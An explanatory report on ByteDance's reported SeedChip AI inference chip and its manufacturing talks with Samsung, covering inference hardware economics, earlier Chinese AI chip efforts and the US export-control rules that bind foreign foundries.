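# SeedChip: ByteDance's plan for its own AI inference chip and its talks with Samsung

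## What an inference chip does and how one gets made

On 11 February 2026, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company ByteDance was developing a chip, code-named SeedChip, for running AI models and was in talks with Samsung Electronics to manufacture it (Mo, Potkin and Pan, 2026, *ByteDance developing AI chip, in manufacturing talks with Samsung, sources say*). ByteDance called the information inaccurate, and Samsung declined to comment.

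ByteDance owns the video app TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, and also runs online shopping and a cloud business called Volcano Engine. Its research division, Seed, founded in 2023, builds its AI models. ByteDance uses AI computing for quite different jobs. Its chatbot, Doubao, passed 200 million daily users in 2026, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026). Seedance generates video. Recommendation models pick the next clip, product or advertisement whenever somebody scrolls. Samsung, the South Korean electronics group, sells two things that a company designing an AI inference chip has to buy. It runs a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, and it is one of the few makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data.

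### Training, inference and the two stages of an answer

A language model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters by running huge amounts of text through the model and correcting them after each error. Inference is running the finished model, with its parameters fixed, to answer users. After paying to train a model, a company also pays for inference on every query.

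ByteDance's bill for running its models has grown fast. In June 2026, Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, said the Doubao models were processing more than 180 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, the Chinese financial daily Securities Times (证券时报) reported in *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). That is about two billion tokens a second, and 1,500 times the volume when the models launched two years earlier.

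An inference chip answers a query in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens at once, produces the first token of the answer, and saves some intermediate results for each prompt token in what is called the key-value cache. In the second, called decode, it generates the rest of the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on all those before it. For each new token, the chip has to read the model's parameters again, along with the conversation's key-value cache.

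The two stages put different demands on a chip. Prefill does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches, so the limit is usually how fast the chip can calculate. Decode fetches nearly as much data but does very little arithmetic on it. According to *FengHuang* (2025), decode moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per calculation as prefill does for Qwen3, a Chinese open model. Decode also takes most of the machines. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from Nvidia's research arm, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) note that the Chinese company DeepSeek assigned ten times as many servers to decode as to prefill when it deployed its V3 model. ByteDance's prices follow the same pattern, though they reflect more than hardware costs. Doubao 2.1 Pro costs 6 yuan per million input tokens, or 1.2 yuan if the system has already processed and stored them, and 30 yuan per million output tokens.

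### Why memory speed limits decoding

If a model has 20 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, and uses all of them for every token, the chip must move 20 gigabytes from memory into the processor to produce each token. With memory that delivers 4.8 terabytes (4,800 gigabytes) per second, the chip can do this 240 times a second, so one user gets at most about 240 tokens per second. Doubling the processor's arithmetic speed would not raise this limit. The limit is about 167 tokens per second on an Nvidia H100, whose memory delivers 3.35 terabytes per second, and 400 on the newer B200, whose memory delivers 8.

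Those speeds depend on HBM, which stacks as many as 16 memory chips and connects them to the processor through a thousand or more parallel pins. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists 1.25 terabytes per second for one stack of HBM3E, the 2023 generation, and about 2 for HBM4, which arrived in 2026. Four HBM3E stacks can therefore deliver slightly more than the 4.8 terabytes per second in the example. An ordinary server memory module delivers 51 gigabytes per second, which would give our user two or three tokens a second.

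No operator would give a whole chip to one user. Once the processor has fetched a block of parameters it can apply them to many conversations before fetching the next block, a practice called batching. The parameters then cross from memory once for the whole group. The stored context does not get cheaper in this way, since each conversation has its own. Davies and colleagues write the time that memory needs for one decoding step as

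time per step = (bytes of parameters + bytes of stored context for all users) ÷ memory bandwidth

and each user receives one token per step.

How much context costs depends on the model's design. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, give 516 kilobytes per token for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 70 for DeepSeek-V3, whose designers compress the store. For a conversation of 8,000 tokens that comes to about 4.1 gigabytes and 0.56 gigabytes. Putting both rates into the formula, with the same 20-gigabyte model and 4.8 terabytes per second, gives these ceilings:

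| Stored context per user | Users in the batch | Data read per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 GB | 1 | 21 GB | 233 | 233 |
| 0.56 GB | 8 | 25 GB | 196 | 1,570 |
| 0.56 GB | 32 | 38 GB | 126 | 4,040 |
| 4.1 GB | 1 | 24 GB | 199 | 199 |
| 4.1 GB | 8 | 53 GB | 91 | 724 |
| 4.1 GB | 32 | 152 GB | 32 | 1,010 |

When 32 users share a chip with the compressed store, each still gets more than half the speed a single user would. With the larger store, going from one user to 32 raises total output only fivefold. The setup in the last row also needs 152 gigabytes of memory, nearly twice what an H100 holds. Memory capacity is often the first limit reached. In an example from *FlashAccel* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 of an H100's 80 gigabytes, and the remaining 16 hold the context of only eight users at about 8,000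 tokens each.

In principle, large enough batches would make arithmetic the limit again. In *MegaScale-Infer*, Seed engineers Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) calculate the batch size needed on Nvidia's older A100, which performs 312 trillion operations a second and reads 2 terabytes a second. Dividing the first figure by the second, and assuming two-byte parameters, they find that a batch needs 156 tokens before multiplying by the parameters takes as long as fetching them. Large models now make this harder to reach because many are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. This saves arithmetic, but the whole model still has to sit in memory, and each batch is split among the experts. In Zhu and colleagues' example, a model with eight experts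 sends each token to two of them, so a batch of 156 gives each expert 39 tokens and the chip's arithmetic units reach at most a quarter of their capacity.

Models of that size run on many chips at once, so the links between chips can limit their speed. Zhao and colleagues calculate that over ordinary 400-gigabit network links, the traffic between experts alone would limit DeepSeek-V3 to 67 tokens per second per user. With the much faster links inside one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, the theoretical limit is about 1,200.

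### What a chip built only for inference can leave out

Nvidia's data-centre chips grew out of graphics processors (GPUs) and are still general-purpose, so the same chip can train a model, serve it or simulate the weather. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is designed for one kind of work, and one built only for inference can leave out much of what a general-purpose chip needs. Training keeps several working values in memory for every parameter and needs arithmetic precise enough that small corrections aren't lost to rounding. Inference keeps only the parameters and the context in memory, and it can use less precise numbers; going from sixteen bits to eight halves the memory a model occupies. An inference chip also doesn't need the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulation requires.

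A bolder design would also cut general computing power. Ma and Patterson of Google wrote in January 2026 that nobody had yet designed a GPU or a Google TPU solely for language-model inference. Companies had instead scaled down their training chips, although decode has little in common with training.

The best estimate of what this wastes comes from *SPAD* (2025), in which Zhang, Ning and colleagues simulated an H100 with reduced hardware. Halving its computing power slowed decode by only 22 per cent, and cutting its memory bandwidth by 40 per cent slowed prefill by 17 per cent. They then proposed a separate chip for each stage. The prefill chip replaces HBM with the cheaper memory used on graphics cards, and is 8 per cent faster than the H100 at 52 per cent lower hardware cost. The decode chip keeps the fast memory but has a smaller processor, and delivers 97 per cent of the H100's decoding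 performance with a 28 per cent lower power rating. Across a whole cluster, hardware cost fell by 19 to 41 per cent. These results are simulated, and nobody has manufactured either chip. The H100 tests used BLOOM-176B, an older model without experts, on sequences of 1,024 tokens.

A chip without HBM would appeal to a Chinese buyer, because US rules restrict the supply of HBM to China as well as that of finished AI chips. But there is no good substitute for HBM in decode yet. The American companies Groq and Cerebras built processors that held everything in SRAM, the very fast memory on the processor itself, but language models grew too large for it and both companies, according to Ma and Patterson, later had to add external memory. By Ma and Patterson's figures, the price of HBM per gigabyte rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025 while that of standard server memory fell, and in 2026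 the prices of all kinds of memory jumped.

Designers of specialised chips have to guess what balance of arithmetic and memory future models will need, because that balance is fixed long before the chip is in use and models change in the meantime. At a batch of 32, Davies and colleagues find that DeepSeek-V3 does about 90 operations for each byte it reads and Llama 3.1 405B about 42, so a chip balanced for one would be poorly suited to the other. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by designing each of their chips to run either stage. When they changed the models and workloads, their clusters still cost 11 to 43 per cent less than the alternative, but that result depends on giving up some of the specialisation.

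The guess is harder for ByteDance than for a company that runs only a chatbot. Its chatbot, Doubao, needs memory bandwidth to produce answers. Video generators generally work by diffusion, starting with noise and refining the whole clip over many passes, and Ma and Patterson identify diffusion as the only recent trend that calls for more computing power and nothing else. ByteDance's recommendation models score candidates without generating output token by token. *RankMixer* (2025), the company's paper on an earlier version, describes a model of about a billion parameters that ranks the Douyin feed. Its successor runs at up to 7 billion parameters on live traffic, and *TokenMixer-Large* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main part of the advertising model uses 60 per cent of the hardware's arithmetic capacity, a level that decoding rarely approaches. A lean decode chip would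 suit the chatbot but not video generation or recommendation. The Reuters report describes SeedChip only as a chip for inference, which could mean any of the three.

A new chip also needs software. Programmers have written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, since 2007, and new models and serving programs usually run on it from the day they appear. The maker of a new ASIC must supply a compiler, a library of tuned routines and debugging tools, and keep extending them as models change. ByteDance would have an easier time than a company selling chips to others, because it needs to support only its own models in its own data centres. It also has engineers who do this kind of work. Zhu and colleagues replaced Nvidia's standard library for communication between chips with their own and, for typical message sizes, moved 4.2 times as much data per second. They also split decoding between two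 types of Nvidia chip, one with fast memory and one with cheap computing power, and got up to 1.86 times the output per unit of cost of a leading serving program running on the fast-memory chip alone. A specialised chip could naturally fill one of the roles in such a cluster, but all of this work ran on Nvidia hardware and relied on Nvidia's tools.

### From design to volume production

Engineers begin a chip project by choosing the workload and deciding how to balance arithmetic and memory. They then describe the circuits in code, simulate them at length and turn them into a physical layout of billions of transistors. The layout has to follow one foundry's rules for one process node, a generation of manufacturing technology named in nanometres. A company that switches from Taiwan's TSMC, the largest foundry, to Samsung late in the project has to redo much of that work.

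Tape-out is when the finished design goes to the foundry. The foundry makes a set of masks, the stencils that print each layer of the circuit, and runs the first silicon wafers through hundreds of processing steps. At an advanced node this takes months, so tape-out must happen months before the first samples arrive. The designers then check that the chip starts, that its memory connections work reliably at full speed, and that real models run on it at the expected speed and power. They can work around some faults in software. Others require corrected masks and another run through the factory, which takes further months, so a company that has samples may still be a long way from a product.

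ByteDance's plans for another chip give some idea of how long it takes to go from a finished design to mass production. Chen (2026) reported in *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU*, citing unnamed sources, that the company aimed to finish designing a new central processor for its servers by early 2027 at the latest and to start mass production in the second half of that year. That would put anything from a few months to most of a year between the two steps. These dates are targets, and the processor would succeed one that ByteDance already uses, so a first AI chip could well take longer.

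The share of manufactured chips that work is called the yield. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so a large chip is more likely to have one. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, and about 63 chips of that size fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. If there is one serious defect for every ten square centimetres, then under the simplest statistical model 44 per cent of those chips have no defect, which leaves 28 good ones per wafer. At 400 square millimetres, 143 chips would fit and 67 per cent would have no defect, which leaves 96 good ones. An order for 100,000 working chips would take around 3,600 wafers at the larger size and 1,050 at the smaller. In practice, designers include spare circuits and switch off the faulty ones, which saves many chips, and a foundry's defect rate usually falls as it gains experience with a node. Still, a company with limited factory capacity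 has a strong reason to keep its chip small by leaving out whatever its workload does not need.

A working processor must still be packaged. The manufacturer mounts it next to its HBM stacks on a base with very fine wiring, fixes the assembly to a substrate (a small, dense circuit board) and tests the whole. A fault at this stage can ruin the memory as well as the processor. Packaging capacity and substrate supply are also limited, and a foundry contract does not remove those limits. In September 2026, *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage* (Wang, 2026) reported that Chinese chip companies and packaging firms were competing for substrates, and that ByteDance was preparing to spend 100 billion yuan (US$14.9 billion) a year on them by 2030.

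## ByteDance's earlier chip projects and its rivals' chips, 2022 to January 2026

ByteDance was recruiting chip designers by March 2021, somewhat earlier than is usually reported. On 16 March 2021 it said it was "building a team" to develop AI chips, according to Qu, in *TikTok owner ByteDance hiring AI chip designers amid China’s tech self-sufficiency drive*. The same day it confirmed that it was working on AI chips for its data centres and on server processors based on designs from the British company Arm, as Zhang (2021) reported in *ByteDance Is Hiring in Beijing, Shanghai to Make AI Chips*. Mo and colleagues write that ByteDance began hiring in earnest in 2022.

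### The chip team

By July 2022 ByteDance was advertising 31 chip jobs on its website, according to Pan in *TikTok owner ByteDance opens 31 chip design jobs*. The jobs covered the whole design cycle, and ByteDance wanted experience with 12nm and 7nm processes for one of them. The company told Pan that its team was at a preliminary stage, exploring application-specific chips for its own services, and that it would neither manufacture the chips nor sell them to others. ByteDance began the effort because it could not find suppliers that met its requirements, according to Sun (2022) in *ByteDance Forays into AI chips*.

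The team had three groups, which *ByteDance Hires Chip Engineers* (Hu, 2022) lists as server chips, AI chips and video cloud chips. TechNode (2022), citing the Chinese outlet China Star Market, lists "imaging chips" instead of video cloud chips, which is probably another name for the same group. The new head of server chips had been a senior employee at the US chip designer Qualcomm, and other recruits came from Arm and from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design unit. A video chip was an obvious project for ByteDance because it has to convert every clip uploaded to TikTok and Douyin into several formats. Data Center Dynamics noted at the time that Google had already built a chip called Argos for that job.

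Estimates of the team's later size come mostly from job advertisements and unnamed sources. In June 2024 the website listed hundreds of semiconductor-related openings, 15 of them for ASIC designers. In September 2025 recent postings showed six. The drop may only mean that ByteDance had filled the posts, since the team had passed 1,000 people by February 2026, according to a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr cited in Charlene Chen's *ByteDance expands chip team to 1,000, advancing four major design lines*.

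Many of these engineers worked in Beijing or Shanghai but formally belonged to a unit in Singapore. Potkin and Mo reported in September 2025 that staff had learned this unexpectedly. Two of their sources said staff found out when ByteDance moved them into a new group on its internal messaging system. The sources did not name the unit, but ByteDance has a Singapore company called Picoheart, which it incorporated in December 2023 and which bought 9.5 per cent of the Chinese memory-chip maker Innostar the following year. Potkin and Mo suggested that a Singapore reporting line might help ByteDance obtain advanced chip technology, because US rules had restricted mainland companies' use of TSMC since late 2023. ByteDance did not respond to their questions.

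It is unclear what the team had produced by then. Potkin and Mo's sources described video-decoding and networking chips as well as a dedicated AI group, and said that the chips ByteDance had released could handle only inference. Five months later, Mo and colleagues wrote that the company had "yet to launch its own chip". These statements could both be true if "released" meant used inside ByteDance and "launch" meant a public announcement like Alibaba's. ByteDance has never disclosed its progress, according to Chen, who also reported that an early in-house central processor had been running at the company since late 2025. Nobody has published a name, specification or volume for any in-house AI chip in use at ByteDance before SeedChip became news.

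### The Broadcom processor

The best-documented of the earlier AI projects involved Broadcom, a US company that designs custom chips for large customers. On 24 June 2024, Reuters' *China's ByteDance collaborates with Broadcom to develop advanced AI chip* cited two sources who said the companies were working on a 5nm ASIC that would comply with US export restrictions and that TSMC would manufacture. One source said design work was well under way, but the chip had not reached tape-out, and neither source expected TSMC to start production that year.

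Such a project was unusual because no Chinese and American companies had publicly announced joint development of a chip at 5nm or below since Washington introduced its controls on advanced chips in 2022. Broadcom had already named ByteDance as a buyer of its Tomahawk and Bailly switches, which connect the machines in a data centre.

Bloomberg's report the same day, which Fortune carried, was more cautious. Its single source said ByteDance and Broadcom had discussed a 5nm chip but had not reached a deal. The source also said Broadcom already supplied an older 7nm AI processor for ByteDance's data centres. If so, ByteDance was using a Broadcom AI chip by mid-2024, and Potkin and Mo's sources may have meant this chip when they spoke of inference chips a year later. Neither account makes that connection, and it is unclear whether ByteDance helped design the 7nm chip.

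ByteDance told Yicai the next day that the Reuters report was false (Lv, 2024, *TikTok Owner ByteDance Denies Reported Tie-Up With Broadcom on Advanced AI Chip*). Lv does not say which part ByteDance disputed. The denial is compatible with Bloomberg's account, since a company that had held talks without signing anything could fairly deny a collaboration.

In September 2024, The Information reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that ByteDance aimed to mass-produce two chips of its own design with TSMC by 2026. According to Quartz's summary of the report, one chip was for training and one for inference, and The Information estimated that they could save ByteDance billions of dollars, although the plans were not final. Tom's Hardware expected Broadcom to design the chips for one of TSMC's 5nm or 4nm processes. It is a reasonable guess that the June processor was one of the two,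 but the June reports mention only one chip.

On US orders, TSMC stopped making advanced chips for Chinese customers late in 2024, and *Further Chip Restrictions on China* lists ByteDance among the companies with designs at stake. The only report of what happened next to the Broadcom project is TweakTown's 2025 article *ByteDance's custom chip made by Broadcom has been canceled*, which is weak evidence because it relays posts from an X account. The post said the project had been "suspended", not canceled. The headline also says Broadcom would lose $2 billion to $3 billion, but the post linked that loss to the threatened US ban on TikTok.

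Potkin and Mo wrote in September 2025 that ByteDance was not outsourcing any chip manufacturing to TSMC, so the 5nm processor had apparently not gone into production there. In February 2026, Mo and colleagues mentioned the processor only as something Reuters had reported earlier. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the project ended, and it is unknown whether SeedChip uses any of its design.

### Alibaba and Baidu in January 2026

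Two of ByteDance's main competitors had AI chips in large-scale use by the time of the SeedChip report. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, set up its chip unit, T-Head, in 2018 by combining a company it had bought with an in-house research team. On 29 January 2026, T-Head launched the Zhenwu 810E, a training and inference chip that Chinese state television had shown the previous September. Caixin's *Alibaba Unveils New AI Chip to Rival Nvidia’s China Offerings* (2026) places the chip's hardware between the A800 and the H20, two chips that Nvidia had weakened to meet US export rules.

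The Zhenwu has 96 gigabytes of memory, 16 more than the A800 and as much as the H20, so it can hold models as large as the H20 can. Its links to other chips carry 700 gigabytes a second, compared with 400 for the A800. Industry insiders told TechNode (2026) that its performance was comparable to the H20's. That is doubtful for decoding, which depends on memory speed, because the Zhenwu uses HBM2e, an older and slower generation of memory than the H20's HBM3.

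Chinese press reports put total shipments at several hundred thousand, more than those of Cambricon, a specialist Chinese AI chipmaker, according to the AI-written summary accompanying Caixin's *Alibaba’s New Processor Shows Applications Are Key to AI Chip Success* (2026). Alibaba says the chip serves over 400 customers, including the national grid operator State Grid, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the carmaker XPeng. Most of these customers probably rent computing time, since the clusters, some with 10,000 chips or more, are in Alibaba Cloud's data centres. The telecoms operator China Unicom is a clearer case of outside demand, since it planned to install the chip in a data centre in Xining, according to Peddie's *Alibaba’s T-Head PPU*.

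Peddie says the chip is made on a domestic 7nm process, but doesn't name the foundry, and reports Alibaba's claim that its components cost about 40 per cent less. According to the X posts that TweakTown relayed, T-Head had been cutting its orders for CoWoS, TSMC's method of packaging processors with HBM. T-Head may therefore have relied on TSMC for some earlier chips, though the posts don't identify them.

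Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, has been working on AI chips for longer. Its chip unit, Kunlunxin, dates from 2011 and began mass-producing its second-generation chip in August 2021. By November 2025 the current model, the P800, was handling the vast majority of Baidu's own inference, a senior executive said in Liu (2025), *Baidu to Launch Next-Gen AI Chip Next Year*. Baidu also sells systems that connect many chips with fast links, such as the Tianchi 256, which holds 256 P800s. Its next chip, the M100, was for inference and due in early 2026, and the M300, for both training and inference, was due a year later, according to LexisNexis' *China’s Baidu unveils new AI processors, supercomputing products*.

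Kunlunxin has more of an outside business than T-Head. It had over 100 corporate clients when it filed for a Hong Kong listing on 1 January 2026, and in August 2025 it won an order worth more than 1 billion yuan ($143 million) from the telecoms operator China Mobile, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Chip Unit Kunlunxin Files for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). Other reported buyers include China Merchants Bank and the carmaker Geely, and NetEase reports installations of dozens to tens of thousands of chips. Estimates of Kunlunxin's 2025 revenue range from more than 3.5 billion yuan, with the unit breaking even, in a Reuters report relayed by Particle News, to about 5 billion in Wallstreetcn's *Kunlun Xin is sprinting for a Hong Kong IPO* (2026). On either estimate, the China Mobile order equals at least a fifth of a year's sales.

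Baidu seems to have depended on foreign factories for longer than Alibaba did. Samsung made Baidu's first Kunlun chip. In September 2024, a person told The Information that TSMC would soon begin making the third generation, according to Quartz. TSMC's halt came soon afterwards. Baidu intends to make the M100 and M300 with domestic suppliers.

T-Head's history also gives some idea of how far behind ByteDance was. T-Head already had an inference chip, the Hanguang 800, when it began work on general-purpose AI processors in 2020. It finished research and testing in early 2023 and had large numbers of the processors in service by 2025. ByteDance started hiring chip engineers in 2021 and had no earlier chip to build on, so on the same schedule it would have its first large AI processor around 2026. Its lack of a public chip in January 2026 is therefore weak evidence that its engineers had failed.

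### Why companies design their own AI chips

Google, Amazon and Microsoft all design AI chips, and they all still buy from Nvidia. One motive is to depend on it less. Another is money: a company that designs its own chip avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin, but it has to pay for the design, the masks and the software before it saves anything. The number of chips it must use to come out ahead is

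break-even volume = one-off development cost ÷ saving per chip

ByteDance reportedly ordered more than 200,000 of Nvidia's H20s in 2024 for over $2 billion, or about $10,000 each. If an in-house chip did the same work for $6,000 and cost $400 million to develop (both figures are invented for this example), ByteDance would break even at 100,000 chips and save $400 million on an order of 200,000. It would need 600,000 chips to save $2 billion. The Information's estimate of billions in savings therefore implies either very large volumes or a much cheaper chip.

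Sravan Kundojjala, an analyst at Strategy Analytics, told Pan in 2022 that cloud companies were building their own AI accelerators to cut costs and get more performance per watt. They can do this because they know exactly what the chips will run. The columnist Tim Culpan compares this with Bitcoin mining, which moved from ordinary processors to graphics chips and then to ASICs. Mining is an ideal case because, unlike an AI model, its calculation stays the same for years. Culpan thought ByteDance would most likely start with its recommendation algorithm.

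Google and Amazon have a further reason, because they rent computing power to others and cheaper chips let them offer lower prices. The research firm DIGITIMES made this point in a September 2025 forecast carried by ohsem.me (2025). It expected high-end cloud ASICs to grow by 21 per cent a year until 2029 and GPUs by 7 per cent. At those rates, ASICs would roughly double over the four years and GPUs would grow by about a third.

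Most of this applies to ByteDance. It has the volume, it controls both the models and the data centres, and its cloud business, Volcano Engine, could rent out in-house chips even if ByteDance never sold one. Security of supply is a much stronger reason for ByteDance than for the American companies, which can buy Nvidia's best products and so need their own chips to compete with those on cost. ByteDance's chip has to compete only with what the company can legally obtain, so it could still be worth building even if Google would not bother with a similar one. In 2024 the legal options were Nvidia's H20 and Huawei's Ascend, and Reuters described competition for both as fierce. ByteDance had already bought Huawei's chips in 2023.

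Unlike the American companies, which can have TSMC make chips of any performance, ByteDance has to keep its chip within US limits or find a factory that is not subject to them.

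## The US rules a foreign factory must follow when it makes AI chips for a Chinese company

Samsung makes most of its advanced chips in South Korea, but it needs US permission to make some of them for Chinese customers because of the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad. The rule can cover a foreign-made chip if the chip, the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant is the direct product of certain American technology or software. In practice, this covers every leading foundry. Samsung's production lines use machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and making advanced chips requires American technology, software and tools, according to *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS),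 the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls.

The AI chip version of the rule applies only if a chip meets both a product test and a destination test. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025 widened the destination test to the whole world. The US government never enforced most of that rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026, but kept the worldwide destination test, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

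Whether a sale subject to US law needs a licence depends on the chip and on who gets it. For an advanced AI chip, the location of the buyer's headquarters matters as well as the delivery address. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that exporters need a licence to supply these chips to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, wherever the chips are going. ByteDance is based in Beijing, so having Samsung deliver to a data centre in Malaysia or to a subsidiary in Singapore would not avoid the licence requirement.

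### The performance limits of 2022 and 2023

The first limits, set in October 2022, applied to a chip only if it had both high computing power and fast links to other chips. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, had to be at least 4,800, and its links had to carry at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second (312 × 16 = 4,992) and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia then sold China the A800, which had the same computing power but slower links.

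BIS concluded that chips like this could train AI models almost as well as the ones it had restricted. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test for links and set limits on two other quantities:

total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

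A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Chipmakers count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Their published speeds already include that factor, so TPP is the published speed multiplied by the bit length. If a chip handles several number formats, the format with the highest TPP counts. Most chips double their speed when the numbers are half as long, which leaves TPP unchanged. The applicable area includes logic chips made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that foundries introduced at around 16nm, but excludes memory stacks.

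For a data-centre chip on its way to China, the limits work as follows:

| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter needs |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 to just under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which can object |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which can object |
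| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | Under 1.6 | Nothing |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | Under 3.2 | Nothing |
| Under 1,600 | Any | Nothing |

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the limits in this table. The chip performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under 2,400. Its 8-bit speed of 296 trillion gives the same result. If it uses the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100, as analysts generally assume, its performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9, which is under 3.2. The H20 therefore needed neither a licence nor a notice under the 2023 limits. The H100, at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, has a TPP of about 15,800.

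The density limit penalises small chips. If Nvidia had put the H20's computing power on a die of less than 740 square millimetres, it would have had to notify BIS, and at 400 square millimetres or less it would have needed a licence. BIS wanted to stop companies from buying many small, efficient chips and combining them. This is awkward for designers because small chips have better yields.

The table does not limit memory speed, which matters most for producing answers (decoding). The H20 reads 4 terabytes a second, more than the H100, and can do 74 eight-bit operations for each byte it reads. That ratio lies between the figures Davies and colleagues give for decoding with Llama 3.1 405B and with DeepSeek-V3. On paper, a chip could stay within the limits and still be well suited to decoding, though slow at training and at processing long prompts. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia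 that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth. That instruction applied only to Nvidia and did not add a bandwidth limit to the table.

### Memory sold separately and memory inside a package

In December 2024 the US restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) itself. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) bases the limit on memory bandwidth density, a stack's bandwidth divided by its area. Exporting memory above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre to China requires a licence. An HBM3E stack delivers about 1,250 gigabytes per second and measures roughly 11 millimetres on each side, so its density is about 10, five times the limit. HBM2, which dates from the previous decade, also exceeds the limit.

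The controls also bind Samsung and SK Hynix, the two Korean companies that make most of the world's HBM. Thompson Hine, a US law firm, explains that the controls reach foreign-made HBM through the foreign direct product rule. An exception allows some shipments that involve American or allied companies operating in China, but it covers only memory below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which is too slow for any current AI chip. ByteDance is also not an allied company.

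The limit applies to memory sold separately. If a manufacturer mounts HBM beside a processor in one package, and the package's main function is processing, BIS classifies the whole package as a processor. Whether it needs a licence then depends on the TPP and density limits. A memory stack does not count as a processor just because it has a thin control chip attached.

If ByteDance bought HBM stacks from Samsung and shipped them to a packaging company in China, perhaps for use with processors made there, Samsung would need a licence. The HBM rule would not apply if Samsung made the processor, mounted its own HBM next to it in Korea and shipped the finished part. A supplier that offers manufacturing, memory and packaging together is therefore worth more to a Chinese customer than one that offers only memory.

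### The foundry due diligence rule

Performance limits work only if the foundry knows how fast a chip is, and it often has to rely on what the customer tells it. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die made by TSMC, which had not been allowed to supply Huawei since 2020. The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, which denied any dealings with Huawei. In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

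Since 2023, BIS had told foundries to investigate any order for a chip that had both HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. In its January 2025 rule, BIS conceded that this was inadequate because chips with fewer transistors could exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order dies with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package several of them together. Some contracts prevented foundries from examining the design. BIS therefore chose criteria that a foundry can check itself, starting with the manufacturing process it uses.

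Under the rule, the foundry goes through these steps:

1. It checks the process. If the chip is a logic chip made at 16/14nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, the foundry must presume that it belongs to the most restricted class and is for data centres, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* explains. The customer's own description of the chip does not change this.
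2. It checks the designer. If BIS has approved the designer, or the designer qualifies as "authorised", the designer can attest that the chip is below the performance limits. That overcomes the presumption, however many transistors the chip has.
3. If the designer is neither, the foundry can package the chip itself, outside China and Macau, and confirm that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM the ceiling rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.
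4. Alternatively, a packaging company that BIS has approved can do the packaging and confirm the same count.
5. If none of these applies, the presumption stands and the foundry needs a licence.

WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) describes the three ways to overcome the presumption similarly. The list of approved designers included Nvidia, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Taiwan's MediaTek from the start. Authorised designers are companies based in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the US that have no Chinese parent and agree to supply information about their orders. Samsung is one of 24 approved packagers, six of them Korean, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026). That let Samsung do both the third and fourth steps for a customer like ByteDance.

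The foundry can count the transistors in two ways. It can multiply the die's area by the maximum number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. This overstates the total, because no real design is packed that tightly, so a chip that passes this test needs no further counting. Otherwise, the foundry can use standard software to estimate the number from the design file. Both methods include the transistors on every die in the package, so a customer cannot get around the limit by splitting one large processor into several small ones.

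A low transistor count removes the presumption that the chip is restricted, but the 2023 limits still apply, so a fast chip can still be illegal.

BIS has changed the rule three times. In February 2025 it corrected the licence requirement. In April 2026, *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for authorised designers to apply for full approval from 13 April to 31 December 2026. Those who apply in time can keep their status for another 180 days. The extension gave more time to Taiwanese and other allied designers, but not to Chinese ones.

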